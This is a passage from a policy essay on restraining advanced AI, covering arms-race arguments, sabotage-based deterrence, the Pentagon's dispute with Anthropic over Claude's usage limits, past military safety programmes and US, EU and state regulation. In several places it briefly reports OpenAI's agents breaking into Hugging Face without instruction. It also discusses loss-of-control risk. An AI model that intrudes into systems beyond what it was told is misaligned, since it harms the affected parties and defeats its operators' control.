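- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and rapid growth is also when control is likely to be hardest.
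- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate people at home as well as abroad. A race would also encourage the government to build it quickly and secretly, without consulting the public.

A racing state might hope that its rivals won't attack because they don't understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. Rivals might also fail to detect the project, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or they might hold off because they expect to win the race themselves, in which case the race is close and nobody can count on victory.

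A state must avoid all three dangers to win. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three would be 51 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma (the stag hunt of the earlier models), which a treaty with verification could resolve.

This is a good answer to people who want to race for the reasons the paper describes. It has less force against the January strategy of the US Department of War, which is about putting existing AI into military use. An officer who wants better drones next year can accept the whole argument without changing any plans. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant American view favours a general technological lead over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

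Their third danger also depends on who decides. Citizens would lose if superintelligence destroyed democratic checks, but a ruler might welcome that. A government can understand the technology and still race to develop it if its leaders care more about their own power than about the country's institutions.

Verification may also be harder than the paper expects. The paper assumes that a superintelligence project would be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But today's most capable models are commercial products, and the companies that make them are also the most likely to build anything more powerful. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from one for a new commercial model.

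### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat a preventive attack as one of the dangers of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of such an attack will deter states from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

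If one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will threaten to sabotage the project. They have a reason to do so whether or not the state can control its AI, because an uncontrolled system endangers everyone and a controlled one would put them at its owner's mercy. They could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, and they propose ways to make it more stable. States would build data centres far from cities, let outsiders see some of what happens inside them, and tell one another in advance how they would escalate.

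Under MAIM, each country would hold back because it feared the other's armed forces, even if its own generals didn't urge restraint. The scheme would therefore suit people who trust self-interest more than good intentions. But the threat has to be credible, and each side has to know what would trigger it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because states can't see a rival's progress clearly or count on sabotage to stop it.

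Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but under MAIM a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on what its spies think a rival is building. Suppose one in every hundred large training runs is a bid for dominance, and the spies classify 90 per cent of runs correctly. They will flag about 11 of every 100 runs, and about ten of those will be harmless. A state that attacks on every warning will start many needless confrontations, but waiting for certainty may mean acting too late.

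More openness would reduce the errors, but it would also help saboteurs find their targets. A country that expected attacks might spread its computers over many sites, bury them or keep copies of its models elsewhere. Each precaution would make sabotage less effective, so saboteurs would need larger attacks to cause the same delay. Even a successful cyberattack might cause a delay of only a few months.

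The second part of the strategy is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The case for relying on military interests is stronger here, because no great power benefits if a terrorist group can make a pathogen. Governments can therefore protect themselves by tracking chips and guarding models without giving up much of what they want AI for.

### Landau-Taylor's prediction and the Pentagon's rules

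In January 2025, Landau-Taylor predicted that if campaigners convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would drive AI research for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology of the past century, and that it would most likely employ the same researchers.

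A year later, the Department of War's AI strategy told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. One of its headings is "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy aims to give the armed forces the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and instructs officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

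So far Landau-Taylor is about half right. The Pentagon did push AI into military use, but it is buying models from companies instead of taking over their research. It also isn't clear that safety campaigners persuaded it, since its strategy mocks idealism. The strategy treats AI as very important and puts less weight on the danger. A government that shared the campaigners' fears might still militarise AI, as he expects, but this case doesn't test that.

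The Pentagon's older rules on autonomous weapons are more cautious. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test them in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. But the directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, or require a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

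The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. A developer that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore relies on the laws of war and on rules that its customer can change.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This kind of contract led to the biggest public dispute so far between a government and a frontier developer. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and the Pentagon started using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

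These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or enforce the limits by technical means. At first, the Pentagon didn't regard the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

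Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allowed surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

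The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military action. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that authority over operations belongs to the president and the Department of War, and that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology a mission depends on.

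Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

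Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But the military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

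### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the wider bans. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

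| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Defence supply-chain statute of 2011 | Federal supply-chain statute of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
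| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, which would be odd if officials expected sabotage. In her view, the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties.

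Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports two of his reasons. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Because Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

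The evidence for that worry was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also gave weight to past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. In the California case, the government's example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that used the commercial version of Claude.

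Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, so the dispute doesn't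 simply divide military and intelligence officials from AI researchers.

On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force.

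On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But the California court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

### Who decides, and does the model work?

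The argument over who decides would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. The Pentagon would still object to a private veto, and Anthropic would still think the law on surveillance was out of date. The Pentagon's objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a country could find it hard to fight a war if each of its suppliers set its own rules for war. But a company can accept the Pentagon's authority to decide how to fight without being obliged to sell it every tool.

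Whether Claude is reliable enough is a separate question, because giving the right official the power to decide won't make the model better at telling a soldier from a farmer. The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about which errors matter. The political scientist Peter Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma in the control of nuclear weapons, which must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The Pentagon feared that Claude would fail to act when ordered, while Anthropic feared that it would kill the wrong people.

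Making an autonomous system refuse fewer legitimate targets can also make it hit more mistaken ones. Suppose a system considers 1,000 targets, 900 legitimate and 100 mistaken. A cautious setting refuses 80 of the mistaken targets and 45 of the legitimate ones. A permissive setting refuses 20 of the mistaken targets and nine of the legitimate ones, so it hits 36 more legitimate targets and 60 more mistaken ones. Engineers can measure these errors, but someone still has to decide which setting is acceptable.

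The appeals court left that decision to the president and the secretary of war. It didn't have to find that Claude was fit for autonomous warfare, so its ruling isn't evidence that Claude is fit. Realistic testing under Directive 3000.09 could provide such evidence, though the results might stay secret.

In this dispute, the developer with a safety mission showed restraint and the military punished it. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, because it may have wanted the right to do so without planning to exercise it. During the Iran war, the military said that humans made the final decisions. But the punishment also gives other developers that want military business a reason not to build in similar restrictions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against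 other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

### Nuclear accidents

Military organisations had to manage dangerous technology long before AI, with mixed results. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. A list the Pentagon published in 1981 contains 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons up to 1980, though none caused a nuclear explosion.

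In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether this record showed good management or good luck. One group of researchers held that organisations can run hazardous technology almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, provide backups and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and operators have little time to intervene. Sagan had expected the records to support the first group, but they mostly supported Perrow.

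A crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 illustrates one of his reasons, because a backup intended to prevent a false alarm could have caused one. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar there, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could ask the crew whether the Soviets had attacked or a cable had failed. One of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, which would have looked very much like an attack.

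Sagan also found that competing interests got in the way of learning. Commanders wanted bombers ready to fly, units that reported near misses risked blame, and secrecy kept outsiders from finding out about them. Nuclear commanders had strong reasons to avoid an accidental explosion, but they also had to deter the Soviet Union and were judged mostly on readiness. In 1974, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, warned that older bombs should be fitted with modern safety devices or retired. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that bombers carrying some of those weapons stood on alert until 1990.

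### Submarines

The US Navy did better with its submarines. On 10 April 1963, the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and the crew then couldn't bring the submarine back to the surface. By the end of that year, the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in.

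Under SUBSAFE, the Navy must have documented proof for every relevant part, including what it is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. A manager who has to deliver a submarine on time can't relax a technical requirement, because that authority belongs to independent engineers. A separate safety office checks both the manager and the engineers. Only a certified submarine may dive without restrictions.

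The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men. The *Scorpion* was not fully SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had postponed some of the work to get it back to sea sooner. Investigators never established why it sank, so nobody can say certification would have saved it. Better designs and training surely helped too. Still, no certified submarine has sunk in more than sixty years, although the Navy was competing hard with the Soviet fleet for much of that time.

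SUBSAFE is the best military argument for trusting self-interest, but the Navy created it only after an accident killed 129 people. Sailors and admirals knew the victims, and engineers could define what they had to prevent. Nobody can yet write an equivalent list of parts and tests for a language model. SUBSAFE's division of authority would be easier to copy, but the January strategy does the opposite by letting a board waive requirements to save time.

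### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had spent 26 years developing, and destroy its stocks. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes how officials came to doubt that weapons with slow and unpredictable effects were worth having. America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its biological programme risked showing poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the offensive programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep some capability.

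The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had ended theirs. The treaty had no inspections that could have proved them wrong. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

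The United States stuck to its decision to give up biological weapons even though the Soviet Union cheated, because Nixon's advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons lost little by not having biological ones. The Soviet government faced the same dangers from an accident but valued the weapons more, and secrecy protected its officials from the public. In the United States, civilians who could overrule the generals made the decision, after scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard had argued for it for years. Washington did first develop the technology for war, as Landau-Taylor says, but it later gave up the weapons.

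These cases suggest that military restraint lasts when the armed forces suffer from their own carelessness, when someone outside the chain of command can block their decisions, or when the weapon has little military value. The first condition may hold for AI that fails on the battlefield. But AI is probably too useful militarily for leaders to renounce it as Nixon did with biological weapons, especially while they believe that whoever gets ahead could win the next war. Losing control of AI resembles a nuclear accident more than a flooded submarine, because commanders may have no small disasters to learn from before a very large one.

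### Talking to China

Nixon didn't need Moscow's agreement to give up biological weapons. But if American leaders believe that advanced AI could decide a war, they are unlikely to hold back without learning what China is doing. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In their separate published accounts, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions.

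After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without being told to, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing would have to work out quickly whether it was under attack. A call from Washington saying the break-in was unintended might help, but Chinese officials would have to believe it, and Washington could say the same thing to hide a deliberate attack.

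In September the two governments announced a way to exchange information, but they did not limit the systems their armed forces may build. A limit would need inspections as well as talks, since the ban on biological weapons had no means of exposing the Soviet programme. Inspectors would have to enter data centres that both countries regard as strategic assets, and each government would have to let its rival learn something about its most valuable technology.

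## When do politicians have a reason to restrain AI?

Only a government can make every AI developer on its territory hold back. In a democracy, the politicians who hold that power need votes, so they have a reason to restrain AI if voters would punish them for failing to do so.

### Harm that costs no votes

Many victims of an AI disaster could not vote against the politicians who allowed it, because they would live abroad, be too young or not yet be born. Others would suffer only after those politicians had left office. Suppose an American rule would prevent harm worth 100, spread evenly over the world's population and the next 20 years. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and a tenth of the harm would come before an election two years away. A politician who counted only what Americans would suffer by then would value the rule at 0.4 (100 × 0.04 × 0.1), and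 would reject it if its burden on Americans were greater than that. Voters care about their children and to some extent about foreigners, so the example exaggerates the problem.

Lobbying can further weaken politicians' incentive to restrain AI. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a safety rule costs five developers $1 billion each and saves 300 million people $30 each, the public gains $9 billion and the developers lose $5 billion. But each developer will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone will write to a senator to save $30.

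### Would regulation make AI more dangerous?

Some sceptics of government in the AI safety field argued in 2024 that these incentives make state control worse than useless. In their view, governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, as they have with climate change and public debt. The sceptics also argued that governments want AI for war, policing and propaganda, so they will restrict civilian uses and push ahead with the most dangerous ones. They cited nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments raced to build bombs while regulating civilian power until the industry stagnated.

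The sceptics also warn that a successful campaign can backfire. In 1970 American environmentalists won a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. The sceptics say it now delays solar farms and high-speed railways, while oil and gas projects receive exemptions. Copyright holders and drivers' unions could similarly use an AI safety law for their own purposes.

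The best reply to the sceptics is that regulating companies and arming the state are separate decisions. A government that does not regulate OpenAI and Anthropic can still spend freely on military AI, and the Trump administration has opposed binding rules for developers while promoting AI in the armed forces. But the Pentagon now buys commercial models, so rules that slowed their development would also slow its own progress. The sceptics were also wrong that no government would consider regulating AI that acts against its operators' intentions, since California passed a law covering that danger in 2025. Their warning about organised groups is harder to answer, because those groups can lobby on any bill.

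### Why rules lag behind

Just Security's essay gives three reasons why governments have done so little to restrain AI. Power has moved to companies, which released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked for 2022. Most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. International bodies, which might coordinate states, handle shared problems badly and have no obvious place for private companies.

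Politicians in a large market have less reason than those in a small one to fear that regulation will drive AI companies away. A legislature can apply its rules to anyone who sells a model on its territory, wherever the developer trained it. A developer might give up its customers in Luxembourg to avoid a law, but not those in California or the whole European Union. The exception is models that a developer uses only internally, which it can move to another country without losing customers.

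In 2025 many governments behaved as one would expect from the essay. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the G7, a group of rich democracies, left the word "safety" out of its statement on AI that year, though it had drawn up a code of conduct for developers in 2023. Britain and the United States removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes. Kraus attributes the change partly to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing commercial success.

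### What American voters want

American politicians came under much more pressure to restrain AI in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strict regulation, thinks these events did more than any others to build support for action in Congress. He cites surveys in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development. Two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly.

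A politician can ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote, however many people share it. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a district where 100,000 people vote, that would be fewer than 1,000 people, and some of them would have opposed the incumbent anyway. They could decide a close race, but a politician in a safe seat has little to fear from them.

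Voters were much more decisive about data centres. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, they backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts. The Cato Institute says these measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, and that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio.

The neighbours of a data centre are a small group with a lot at stake, as Olson's theory requires, but they seldom object because of AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. The Center for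 AI Safety adds that developers can build elsewhere, or improve their models without new data centres. The limits that voters imposed most directly in 2026 may therefore do little to prevent a loss of control.

### Rival lobbies, both with AI money

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter ones. Anthropic gave it $40 million, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

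NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) gives a different count of $44.4 million for regulation and $27.9 million against. By either count, supporters of regulation spent heavily, though Olson's theory might suggest that the industry's opponents of regulation would face no rival. But much of the supporters' money came from Anthropic and from people who had grown rich in the AI industry, not from ordinary voters, and a lobby that relies on Anthropic may be reluctant to support rules that would hurt the company.

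Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

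The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million to help him. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he then publicly supported state AI rules. The money may have helped to defeat Bores, but it didn't stop Lasher or Donalds from taking up a popular position.

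### Did AI decide the midterms?

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

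A survey analysis in Talking Points Memo argues that the backlash against data centres helped the Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him. The survey can't easily distinguish those people from voters who turned against his party because of data centres.

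CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. The 56 per cent figure is consistent with this, because voters could call several issues major, and more cited corruption and the cost of living. Even Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. AI probably added to a victory that the Democrats would have won anyway.

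Politicians may still act on the belief that data centres mattered to voters. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign commercial mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle.

### The White House Accord

Five weeks before the midterms, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI.

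On 3 December the White House announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a process for keeping models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

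The promise about computer systems addresses what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the companies and the government responded to that incident. But signatories hire their own auditors and face no legal penalty under the Accord if they break their promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. For now, the Accord lets Trump tell worried voters that he has acted, and it doesn't slow the companies he wants to stay ahead of China.

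On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force is to consult groups including companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first meeting it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, Hashim and Irwin write. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to set up a way to report incidents. Trump created the Force without Congress, so it cannot by itself impose new legal duties on developers.

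The Justice Department has a task force on superintelligence, which will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI. Under its founding memorandum, quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it must also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

### States, Congress and the veto

Most of America's binding rules on AI safety come from the states. In early December 2026 the main laws and bills stood as follows:

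| Law or bill | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers must publish safety protocols and disclose breaches | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | Companies must guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring | The state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices |
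| Connecticut, SB 5 | A broad set of AI rules | The governor signed it in 2026 despite industry objections |
| Utah, HB 286 | Large developers would publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days | Died in the state senate; its author plans to bring it back |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act | National rules for developers that train the largest models | In the House, where its sponsors are revising it |

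The White House and much of the industry want to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

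Utah's bill came from a Republican, Doug Fiefia, and passed a committee without dissent. In February the White House called it "unfixable", and it failed. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Local issues may explain his victory, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

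The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November that states be allowed to keep laws more protective than the federal one. At a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, argued for a single standard because differing rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Fiefia answered that states have acted because Congress hasn't.

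Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Those that haven't passed will lapse in January, when the new Congress meets. A bill will then need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Trump has threatened to veto any "insane" bills, according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

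Congress can still question executives under oath and attach AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. But legislators also have their own interests. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Europe and China

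The European Union has gone further than Congress. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. But the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It also exempts AI used only for military purposes.

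The Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The delay also suited European politicians, because the duties for these systems fall on thousands of European businesses, while the strictest duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies.

France's behaviour supports this explanation. According to Kraus, France proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, but 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In between, the French developer Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former minister and Mistral co-founder, warned that the law "could kill Mistral".

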